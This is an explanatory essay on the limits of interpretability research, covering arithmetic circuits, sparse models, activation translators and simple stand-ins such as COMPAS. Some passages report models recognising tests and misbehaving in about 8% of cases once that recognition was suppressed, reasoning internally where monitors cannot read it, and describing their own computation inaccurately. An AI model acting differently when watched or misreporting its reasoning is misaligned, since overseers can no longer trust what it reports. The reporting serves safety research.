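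The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much compute as it takes to run 5,695 random inputs, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error of under 30%, while a sample of that size would usually contain no such event.

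This is strong evidence for the matching sampling principle in wide random networks that are not too deep. It also shows that researchers can account for noise accurately without proving anything about the worst case. But the method does not carry over directly to trained networks. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (an MLP is a plain layered network), some complicated deviations that are negligible in a random network can become important through training. Someone would have to specify which of these deviations the method should track.

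ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the advice about a network's structure each time training changes the weights. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the method becomes less reliable once the weights are no longer random.

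Even the base case is unfinished for deep networks. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have run a contest for better estimates, in which entrants could use any method. The first phase used random networks with 32 layers of 256 units. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the most successful methods tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to give methods like Wu and colleagues' a better chance. That phase offered $100,000 in prizes and closed to submissions on 17 October 2026.

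*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), an entry from the first phase, describes replacing random inputs with a fixed set of carefully spaced ones, the same for every network. The entry scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. A method can therefore beat sampling without explaining the network. To count as an explanation, it also has to be mechanistic, a term ARC has not been able to define.

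ARC had hoped to avoid needing a definition of "mechanistic". With N samples, the squared error of random sampling is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic method always does slightly better, so that the sum of its squared errors over all N is finite. If so, researchers could have looked for methods with this precisely defined property and might have found mechanistic ones along the way. But in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on 4 December that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they checked in the proof language Lean. The counterexample disproves one version of the conjecture and makes it very likely that the main version is false.

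The counterexample does not contradict the matching sampling principle, which only requires doing as well as sampling. Hilton and colleagues consider it a small setback for that principle, but a larger one for the hope of replacing it with something simple and formal. They also note that methods with carefully spaced inputs often have the finite total without being mechanistic, so the total would have been an imperfect test even if the conjecture had been true.

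### Is the standard too strict?

ARC expects more of an explanation than people ordinarily do. A doctor can explain how the heart pumps blood without calculating from its anatomy how often it will miss a beat. Most people who learned that the ten-weight network subtracts one number from the other would say they understood it. The 22 bits about nearly equal constants matter only to someone who wants to know the error rate.

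But a looser standard makes it easy to stop too soon. The account of the five neurons that compare maximums is correct and easy to follow, but trying to calculate the 95.3% shows how much it leaves out about the 432-weight network. ARC also wants numbers because it is concerned with rare failures, and a good description of typical behaviour may not help with those.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that anyone who hopes to understand large language models completely must first be able to explain networks like these, because language models can easily do the same tasks. This argument is hard to dispute if "completely" has ARC's meaning, but it doesn't rule out a useful partial explanation of a large model.

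ARC's standard is also too lenient in one respect for judging whether a network contains a simple algorithm. It accepts explanations that are as long as the network and that no person can read, so a future method might pass the test on the 432-weight network without helping people understand how it works. But someone might also find a simple algorithm that accounts for all 16 neurons and still fail the test because the small errors add up. The failure to pass the test so far is therefore weak evidence that the network contains no simple algorithm.

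The 432-weight network is better evidence for Segerie's point that a short description isn't necessarily one people can understand. At 32 bits each, the weights take up 13,824 bits, about as much information as 2,800 words of English at Nielsen's rate. They describe the network exactly, and a person could read them all in a few minutes. ARC's researchers have had them all along and still cannot explain why the network is right as often as it is.

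## How much of a large language model has been explained?

An 8-billion-parameter language model has about 18 million times as many weights as the network that the Alignment Research Center cannot fully explain. Researchers studying models this large usually choose one narrow task, look for the parts of the model that matter for it, and describe what those parts do. Arithmetic is a good test because researchers know the method taught at school and could recognise it inside a model.

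### Who got the drink?

The best-known early attempt is *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The short rule "choose the name that has appeared only once" gives the right answer, Mary, which is the indirect object.

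Wang and colleagues found a circuit made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted those 26 into seven groups. Some heads detect that John occurs twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to John. Heads called name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

To test the circuit, the researchers replaced every other head's activity with its average. "Mary" was typically about 35 times as likely as "John" in the full model, and about 22 times as likely with the circuit alone. The researchers measured this gap on a logarithmic scale, where it fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

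The model uses 26 heads to carry out a rule that can be stated in one sentence. Two of them make the right answer less likely, and eight others do little until researchers switch off the name movers, when they take over the copying. In 2023 Callum McDougall and colleagues found that one of the two unhelpful heads has a more general function. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head makes the word less likely, which accounts for about 77% of its effect on ordinary text. Joseph Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that scores like the 87% depend heavily on how researchers switch off the rest of the model.

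The backup heads are an example of self-repair, in which other parts of a model make up for a missing one. When this happens, switching a part off no longer shows what that part does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists self-repair among the reasons complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach.

### Eighty pages of rules for adding

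In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, using problems such as "226 − 68 =" that covered all four basic operations. The models process each of these numbers as a single symbol, so they don't receive the separate digits that the school method uses.

In Llama 3 8B, the model studied most closely, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation of an arithmetic problem to the last position in the text. Neurons in the second half of the model then produce the answer. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, are enough for the model to answer correctly.

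Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Several neurons together can identify the answer, though no single one does. For 226 − 68, one neuron might raise the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers from 120 to 160. Only 158, the correct answer, is in all three sets. McCracken and colleagues described modular addition in much the same way, as the overlap of several sets of candidates.

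Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. They could not identify a pattern in the rest. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen for each problem, reduced accuracy almost to zero.

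The researchers conclude that the models use a bag of heuristics rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. These heuristics are much shorter than a table of answers, which would need about half a million entries to cover every addition of two whole numbers with a total of at most 1,000. But even at one line per neuron, the rules for addition would fill 80 pages. Covering other operations would take many more pages, because about 45% of the neurons important for each operation matter only for that operation.

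Knowing these rules is also not enough to predict when the model will make a mistake. On average, more of the relevant neurons were available for the problems that the model got wrong than for those it got right, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. To predict its mistakes, a person who knew every rule would still need to know how strongly each neuron responds to each pair of numbers.

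### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied how three models add whole numbers from 0 to 99: GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also examined, and Llama 3.1 8B.

Inside these models, each number has a place on a line and on four circles. Going once around the circles takes 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which the height shows how large a number is and the direction shows its place in a cycle. To add two numbers, a model could add their angles on every circle, as in the small networks that do modular addition. For 36 + 59, this gives:

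| Numbers per turn | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, without full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 |

Neighbouring numbers on the largest circle are only 3.6° apart, so the smaller circles help distinguish them, as the extra circles do in modular addition.

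To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced its activity for that number with the right number's point on the helix. At best, this restored 86% as much support for the right answer as copying over the model's actual activity for the right number. A polynomial with the same number of terms restored 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

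In GPT-J, attention heads in the middle layers bring the helices for both numbers to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model builds the new helix with the same trigonometric identities as the Clock method, but they could not isolate this step. Researchers still disagree about whether even tiny networks use the Clock, so calling GPT-J's method by that name is partly a guess.

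The idea of adding angles takes half a page to explain, but applying it to individual neurons takes far more space. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a formula to each of the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total. Each formula has 27 adjustable numbers, or about 124,000 across all the formulas. When the formulas replaced the real inputs to these neurons, the model performed about 75% as well.

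GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 additions right, while exact rotation would get them all right. The experiments that replaced the model's activity don't explain its errors, because they used only problems it could already solve. When the model had to multiply by 1.5, divide by 5 or solve a simple equation, the helix worked less well than a general-purpose summary of the activity with the same number of dimensions.

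### Ninety-twoish, ending in five

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, computes 36 + 59. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of many more features, each meant to represent one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a range of numbers. They could then graph which features influenced which others on a given prompt, and test the graph by suppressing or strengthening features in the real model.

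The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One adds approximate values, such as numbers near 40 and 60, and gets roughly 92. The other handles the last digits. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Children also memorise that 6 and 9 make 15, but the model doesn't carry the 1 as they do. It doesn't need to, as long as the approximate path's estimate is off by less than 5. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described carrying the 1. Anthropic cites this kind of mismatch as a reason to look inside a model instead of relying on what it writes about itself.

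The three accounts of addition are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. The circle with ten numbers per turn contains the same information as the last-digit path, and the line and the largest circle give the approximate size. Nikankin and colleagues count a neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 5 as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe it as following a wave that repeats every ten numbers. Researchers who examine one neuron at a time will find thousands of rules, even if a common geometric pattern generates many of them.

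Researchers still disagree about how much that pattern explains. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix for the sum, described by nine numbers, sometimes captured the useful activity at the last position better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions. This is good evidence that the neurons share a representation of the answer. Nikankin and colleagues, who also studied subtraction, multiplication and division, regard the waves as only part of a more complicated mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that a model may combine rotation with other methods. The sum's helix had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of their three models, than in the other two.

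None of these studies found the addition algorithm taught in school. The models may still use another compact algorithm, and adding angles could plausibly account for much of the computation. But nobody has shown how a language model combines the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum, or written down a short procedure that also reproduces the model's mistakes.

### A quarter of the prompts

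Addition is a favourable case because researchers know what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts, most of which were short, and wrote that even their successful examples captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so this figure does not measure how much of the model they explained. According to Anthropic, understanding the graph that the method produces for a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human effort.

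Some of the loss occurs before anyone looks at a graph. The features come from a second network, which learns to describe the model's activity with a small number of active features at a time but never reproduces it exactly. In 2024 OpenAI rewrote some of GPT-4's activity using 16 million features and put the result back into the model. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Anthropic's substitute neurons gave the same output as the original ones in only about half of cases. To trace each prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing activity back in as an unexplained term.

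Better features could in principle remove this error. The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 trying to improve them, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that a significant error remains and "shows no signs of going away". The team also found it hard to judge how useful a smaller error would be. It had expected classifiers built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better, but most did not. The features were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model.

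Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks networks mostly don't have the problem that features were meant to solve. Researchers turned to features because they believed that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence. In one example, a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy" came to respond during training to "diy" as well, and then to "do it yourself". The text it ends up responding to looks arbitrary unless one knows how the neuron developed. He also reports that ordinary improvements to the design of an old image network made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, whereas earlier researchers had understood almost none.

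testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises further evidence from Goodfire. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations from a language model raised its loss by only 2.9%. The essay praises this work but recalls that people wanted interpretability partly to anticipate how a model will behave in situations that nobody foresaw. The difficulty, it argues, depends on the data. An average over ordinary text can stay almost the same even if the discarded activity matters greatly for a few unusual prompts. Explaining 97% of the performance would therefore not be the same as explaining 97% of what the model can do.

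### Networks with mostly zero weights

Some of the difficulty comes from how people train networks. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most weights forced to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

The researchers gave the models simple tasks in Python code. In one task, a model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second neuron's output to copy its type. A person can follow these steps from input to output.

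For each task, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could without hurting its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the model had no other way to get the answer.

A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The zero weights need no explanation, but a non-zero weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining it on one task may not cover everything it does.

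These results weaken the argument that a model has to be tangled because its subject matter is. Two models can predict text equally well and still use circuits of very different sizes for the same task. The procedure for some simple tasks became shorter, but a sparse model must still store whatever it knows about the world, so the blogger 1a3orn's point about facts stands.

If the total number of weights is fixed, forcing more of them to zero makes a model less capable. A larger model can make up for this, but the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights and keep the circuits readable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports no sign that such methods will become efficient enough for the most advanced models.

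OpenAI's researchers also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, and trained "bridges" that translate activity between the two. Running text through some layers of each model still gives good predictions. If this worked for large models, people could study a behaviour in the sparse model, which is easier to read, but they would have to check that the dense model produces the behaviour in the same way.

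### A change of 26 bytes

People often want to explain a change to a model rather than the whole model. For example, a company may train a finished model a little further and want to know what the extra training did. That explanation can be far shorter than any explanation of the whole model.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. Training just 13 numbers got a version of the language model Qwen2.5 with about 8 billion parameters to solve 91% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 208 bits, which at Nielsen's rate is about as much information as 42 words of English.

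LoRA, the usual way to make a small change to a model, adds the product of two narrow grids of numbers to a grid of weights. Even the narrowest version has at least as many trainable numbers as the model's activity has dimensions, typically thousands. The new method, TinyLoRA, can train as few as one. On harder problem sets, including some from mathematics competitions, it kept 90% of the improvement while training a thousandth as many numbers.

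The 13 numbers were enough when the model was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Training the model to imitate worked answers instead required changes 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same performance. One plausible reason is that imitation also teaches the model the examples' wording, which takes up space without improving its mathematics.

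The 26 bytes describe a change to the model rather than mathematical reasoning itself. The 91% is the score of the whole model, and 208 bits are too few to encode English vocabulary or the methods of arithmetic, so the original model must already have contained nearly everything it needed. The description is short only because it leaves out the billions of original weights and the procedure that converts 13 numbers into changes to them. Its length also doesn't show what the change does. The change might make the model check its work or write longer solutions, and researchers would need other experiments to find out.

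Small changes to a model's activity can also have large effects. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that it never misbehaved in the company's existing tests, but the model had become good at recognising when it was being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Jack Lindsey's team computed a direction in the model's activity from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it to reduce the activity related to being tested. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The researchers were able to fix the test this way while understanding very little of how the model worked.

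### Reading a model without reverse-engineering it

Successes like this one are partly why the largest interpretability teams have changed their aims. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such translations in some of the monitors it runs on its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

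The team also has practical reasons to hurry. Until now, people have been able to catch many problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their work internally, monitors will have to examine what happens inside them.

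Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to translate a language model's activity into words using two copies of the model. The first copy turns a list of activity values into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the values from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction more accurate. The descriptions became more informative during training and showed, for example, that a model had inferred a user's occupation from the context.

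During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model's activity indicated that it was being tested, although the model had not written this. The researchers had to confirm their findings with other methods because training rewards a description for helping the second copy reconstruct the activity, not directly for being true. Even an accurate description would cover only what information is present at one point in the model, not how the weights produced it. For 36 + 59, the description might be "a number near 92", which would give no clue to how the model had added.

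Anthropic is also working on simpler translators. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present preliminary results for one that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It applies one fixed calculation per layer, and it revealed intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

The Google DeepMind team does not think ambitious reverse-engineering is useless or should stop. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls it one bet among several and proposes to judge it by whether it helps with concrete tasks. *Reverse engineering*, a page in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on it. The Alignment Research Center is still looking for explanations that account for all of a network's performance. Cammarata thinks the prospects for understanding whole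 networks may be far better than he had feared.

OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about an acquisition or partnership. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Cammarata says he has found mostly legible neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and plans to publish the details in a companion paper.

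## Can a short rule stand in for an opaque model?

People who can't read a model's weights can still try to predict its answers with a stand-in model, which is a simpler rule or model fitted to the opaque model's inputs and outputs. A good stand-in shows that the opaque model's behaviour has a short description, but not that the model works the same way inside, since different mechanisms can give the same answers.

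### Two facts about a defendant

COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its owner keeps the formula secret, so its opacity is largely the deliberate kind that Burrell described. It also isn't a neural network, and *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) says it came out of years of sociological research. A simple substitute for COMPAS is therefore weak evidence about what networks contain, but a good example of what a substitute can and can't do.

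Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a simple linear formula with only two inputs, a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, is nearly equivalent to COMPAS. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* gives an accuracy of 65.4% for COMPAS and 66.6% for a formula with seven inputs. More complicated algorithms never improved on the two inputs, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

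Dressel and Farid contrasted their two inputs with the 137 that they attributed to COMPAS. The company that owns COMPAS, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score has only six inputs, and that most of the 137 items assess a defendant's needs. It declined to give Motherboard more details. The number depends partly on what counts as an input. In the documentation that Rudin and colleagues studied, COMPAS combines questionnaire answers into a few subscales, such as substance abuse, and adds these to two figures for the defendant's age. By their list, the general risk score uses three subscales built from 26 questions. With the two age figures, that makes five inputs if one counts the subscales, or 28 if one counts the questions.

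The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had fitted and tested their formula on the same data, which can make a formula look better than it is. The risk is small for a formula with two weights and a cut-off, fitted to thousands of people. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, fitted their own formula to five facts about each defendant and got 68% right, compared with 65% for COMPAS. But they used the same records from one Florida county, so such a formula might do worse elsewhere.

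Accuracy can also be too easy to match. In one of Lin and colleagues' datasets, only 11% of the defendants were arrested again for a violent crime. COMPAS was right about 89% of them, but so is a rule that uses no inputs and predicts that nobody will be violent. In two datasets from other states, adding ten facts about each person barely changed a formula's accuracy but improved its ranking of people by risk. A stand-in can therefore equal a model's accuracy and still lack information that matters to a court.

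### Equal accuracy, different answers

Two models can be right equally often and disagree about many individuals. Dressel and Farid also asked volunteers on the internet to predict what 1,000 defendants would do. According to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the volunteers' pooled answers were right in 67% of cases and COMPAS in 65.2%, and the two agreed about 69.2% of the defendants. These figures determine the rest:

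| | COMPAS right | COMPAS wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers right | 507 | 163 |
| Volunteers wrong | 145 | 185 |

The volunteers matched COMPAS's accuracy but disagreed with it on 308 people. At the same accuracies, they could have disagreed with it on as many as 678. Likewise, the two-input formula's accuracy doesn't show how often its predictions agree with those of COMPAS.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) illustrates the problem with 100 cases described by two binary digits, 25 for each combination. The right answer is the parity of the digits, which is "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. A formula that adds up weighted inputs and applies a cut-off cannot compute parity, and gets at most 75 cases right. Four different sets of answers reach 75, and any two of them disagree on 50 cases.

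On the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found a linear formula that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of the nearly equally accurate formulas one chose.

Disagreement is sometimes rarer. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used data from prisons in Catalonia to build 78 simple scoring systems of similar accuracy. On average, two systems picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people. The systems weighted the facts very differently, yet all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people, and most of the other cases were close to the cut-off. This result is hard to compare with that of Marx and colleagues, who looked for the formula whose predictions differed most, whereas Singh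 and Castillo averaged over pairs. The 78 systems also had to meet extra conditions, such as never lowering someone's score for a worse record, which left less room for their predictions to differ.

Even a stand-in that predicts a model's answers well can mislead people about the reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores and concluded that race affected the scores even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest score at each age, which usually belonged to someone with no criminal history. These scores fell by about 0.056 points a year up to the age of 33, but by only 0.021 points a year after 50. If COMPAS treats age this unevenly, a linear formula can attribute an effect of age to race, because age and race are correlated in the data. Nobody outside the company that makes COMPAS can check, because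 the COMPAS formula is secret.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin calls short formulas that approximate an opaque model summaries of its predictions rather than explanations. A formula that agrees with the model 90% of the time gets one in ten of the model's predictions wrong, and its users don't know which one. Rudin points out that if the formula always agreed with the model, nobody would need the model.

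### Why a simple rival often exists

Rudin would rather replace the opaque model with a simple one. Her best-known example, a rule as accurate as COMPAS, predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that simple rivals like this should be common. They start from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

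The main example uses the credit records of people who did or did not repay a loan, with 23 facts about each person. Seven methods, including a neural network with eight layers, all got between 69% and 74% of cases right. The models relied on different facts. Scrambling the figures for how much of their credit limit people were using raised the error of one model by 23% and had no effect on another. A decision tree, which uses a short series of questions to sort people into only seven groups, was right about 72% of the time, the same as the neural network.

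A general geometric argument suggests that the more good models there are, the more of them should be simple. It treats every possible model as a point in a space, with models close together if they make similar predictions. The good models fill some region of this space. If every complicated model has a simple one within a distance d, then every ball of radius d centred on a model contains a simple model. A larger region has room for more separate balls, and so for more simple models. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses this kind of reasoning to prove, under certain assumptions, that a good simple model exists before anyone has found it.

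Chance helps make the region large. Two people with identical records may behave differently, and no model that uses only the records can then predict both correctly. Many of the intricate patterns a complicated model could find in past cases are therefore due to chance, so it predicts new cases little better than a simple model does. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) passes on a practical test, which is to try several very different methods. If they all perform about equally well, a simple model of similar accuracy may well exist.

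The argument is much weaker for images and language, because there may be no simple model that is nearly as accurate as a good network. A single pixel means almost nothing by itself, and a few questions about individual pixels will not distinguish a cat from a car. Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought major gains in computer vision, and Rudin and colleagues make their case mainly for tables of meaningful facts with uncertain outcomes. The next word of a text is uncertain too, but that isn't enough for a simple model to predict it well, because good predictions also require a huge number of facts about balloons, tires and everything else people write about.

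Even where the argument holds, it suggests only that some simple model performs as well as the opaque one, which may still work in a complicated way.

### From a network to a theorem about knots

In 2021 researchers at DeepMind worked with the mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby to look for an unknown relation between two descriptions of knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. For most knots, the space around the loop has a natural geometry, with calculable lengths and a volume. The signature of a knot is an even whole number that comes from a quite different part of knot theory.

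The team trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. It did far better than chance, which suggested that the two were related. They then used attribution, which measures how strongly a network's output responds to small changes in each input. Three inputs stood out, all describing the surface of a tube around the knot. One is the distance λ travelled in going once along the knot. The other two are the components a and b of the movement in going once around the knot.

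Juhász and Lackenby combined the three into a single number, the natural slope:

slope = λa / (a² + b²)

The signature is roughly half the slope. If λ is 12, a is 0.5 and b is 1.2, the slope is 6/1.69 ≈ 3.6. Half of that is 1.8, and the nearest even number is 2.

The team first conjectured that the difference between the slope and twice the signature could never exceed a fixed multiple of the volume plus a constant. Several large collections of knots fitted the conjecture, but the researchers then managed to construct knots that broke it. The corrected statement, which *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021) proves, is

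|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³

Here c is a constant, and r is a length that is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path. A refined version corrects the slope for short paths that wind around the knot an odd number of times, which restores a limit based on volume alone.

This is one of the best examples of an opaque model leading people to a short truth that nobody had known. But people got from the network only a hint that there was something to find and a list of the inputs that mattered. They had to invent the slope, discover that the first conjecture was false and prove the second. The theorem is also about knots rather than the network. It limits how far the signature can be from half the slope, but it doesn't reproduce the network's predictions or mistakes.

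### Reading the hospital in an X-ray

A short rule can also explain much of a network's success and still be the wrong rule. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a 2018 study of a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network did very well at first but much worse on images from other hospitals. It had relied on traces that X-ray machines left in the images, including those from a machine in an intensive care unit where most patients were at high risk.

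In that study, by John Zech and colleagues, about 34% of the images from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. Given one image with pneumonia and one without, the network gave the first a higher score 93% of the time. A rule based only on which hospital system an image came from would have scored 86% on the same test, counting ties as half. On images from a third hospital system, the network scored only 82%. It had partly learned to predict pneumonia by recognising the hospital system.

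Researchers have had more trouble finding a short rule for how networks recognise a patient's race. Judy Gichoya and colleagues (2022) reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans with high accuracy, although doctors know of no sign of race in such images. The researchers tested likely clues, such as body mass, breast density and disease, but none predicted race nearly as well as the networks did. The networks still succeeded when images were filtered so heavily that people could hardly recognise them as X-rays.

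*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) traced part of models' ability to recognize race to the way hospitals take and process the images, which differs between groups of patients in the datasets. In the pneumonia case, researchers already had a label for the clue that mattered, the hospital, but for race they have to think of each clue before they can test it. The signal may also consist of many weak clues that have no short summary.

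### Guessing a language model's next word

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tried to summarise language models with rules about short sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each rule takes up to seven of the latest tokens and either keeps each one, ignores it or lets it stand for any token. The rule's prediction is based on what followed matching sequences in the training text. For "the tired dog", one rule might match "the", then any word, then "dog", and predict whatever came next most often.

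There are 378 rules of this kind. For each token, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's and checked whether the two had the same top prediction. For comparison, he also used a single fixed method for every token, which uses the longest recent sequence, up to seven tokens, that occurs in the training text.

| Text | Model's parameters | Agreement with the best rule for each token | Agreement with the fixed method |
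|---|---|---|---|
| Simple children's stories | 160 million | 79% | 57% |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 billion | 68% | 44% |

The higher figures are impressive, but Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's answer, which makes agreement easier. Naming one of 378 rules takes about 8.6 bits, while naming the predicted token directly, from a vocabulary of 32,678, takes only about 15. With one rule for each token in the vocabulary, each always predicting its own token, some rule would match the model's top prediction every time. Nguyen shows, however, that as he allowed more rules, their full sets of probabilities also came closer to the model's, which would not happen if each rule put all its probability on one token.

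Nguyen calls the result a description and not an explanation, because nobody can say in advance which rule will fit. The fixed method doesn't have this problem, but it disagrees with the model on nearly half of the tokens in the stories and more than half in Wikipedia. The rules are short, but like the telephone directory they depend on a very long list, which here is the text in which they look things up. The stories contain 480 million tokens, or about 7.2 billion bits at 15 bits each, whereas the model's weights take up 5.1 billion bits even at 32 bits each.

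Agreement also falls quickly as passages get longer. If the misses were independent, a 79% match rate per token would produce a perfect match on a 20-token sentence less than 1% of the time.

The rules worked best where the model had seen a sequence often, or where models trained on the same text in a different order made nearly the same prediction. For rare sequences, the quality of the match varied widely. Model size made little difference, since the best rules agreed with a story model of 1.4 billion parameters about as often as with one of 160 million. But Nguyen doesn't expect rules about literal words to cover a request for something like a rhyming poem about mathematics. He suggests that rules about categories of words might go further, if they could be found.

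### Familiar cases and new ones

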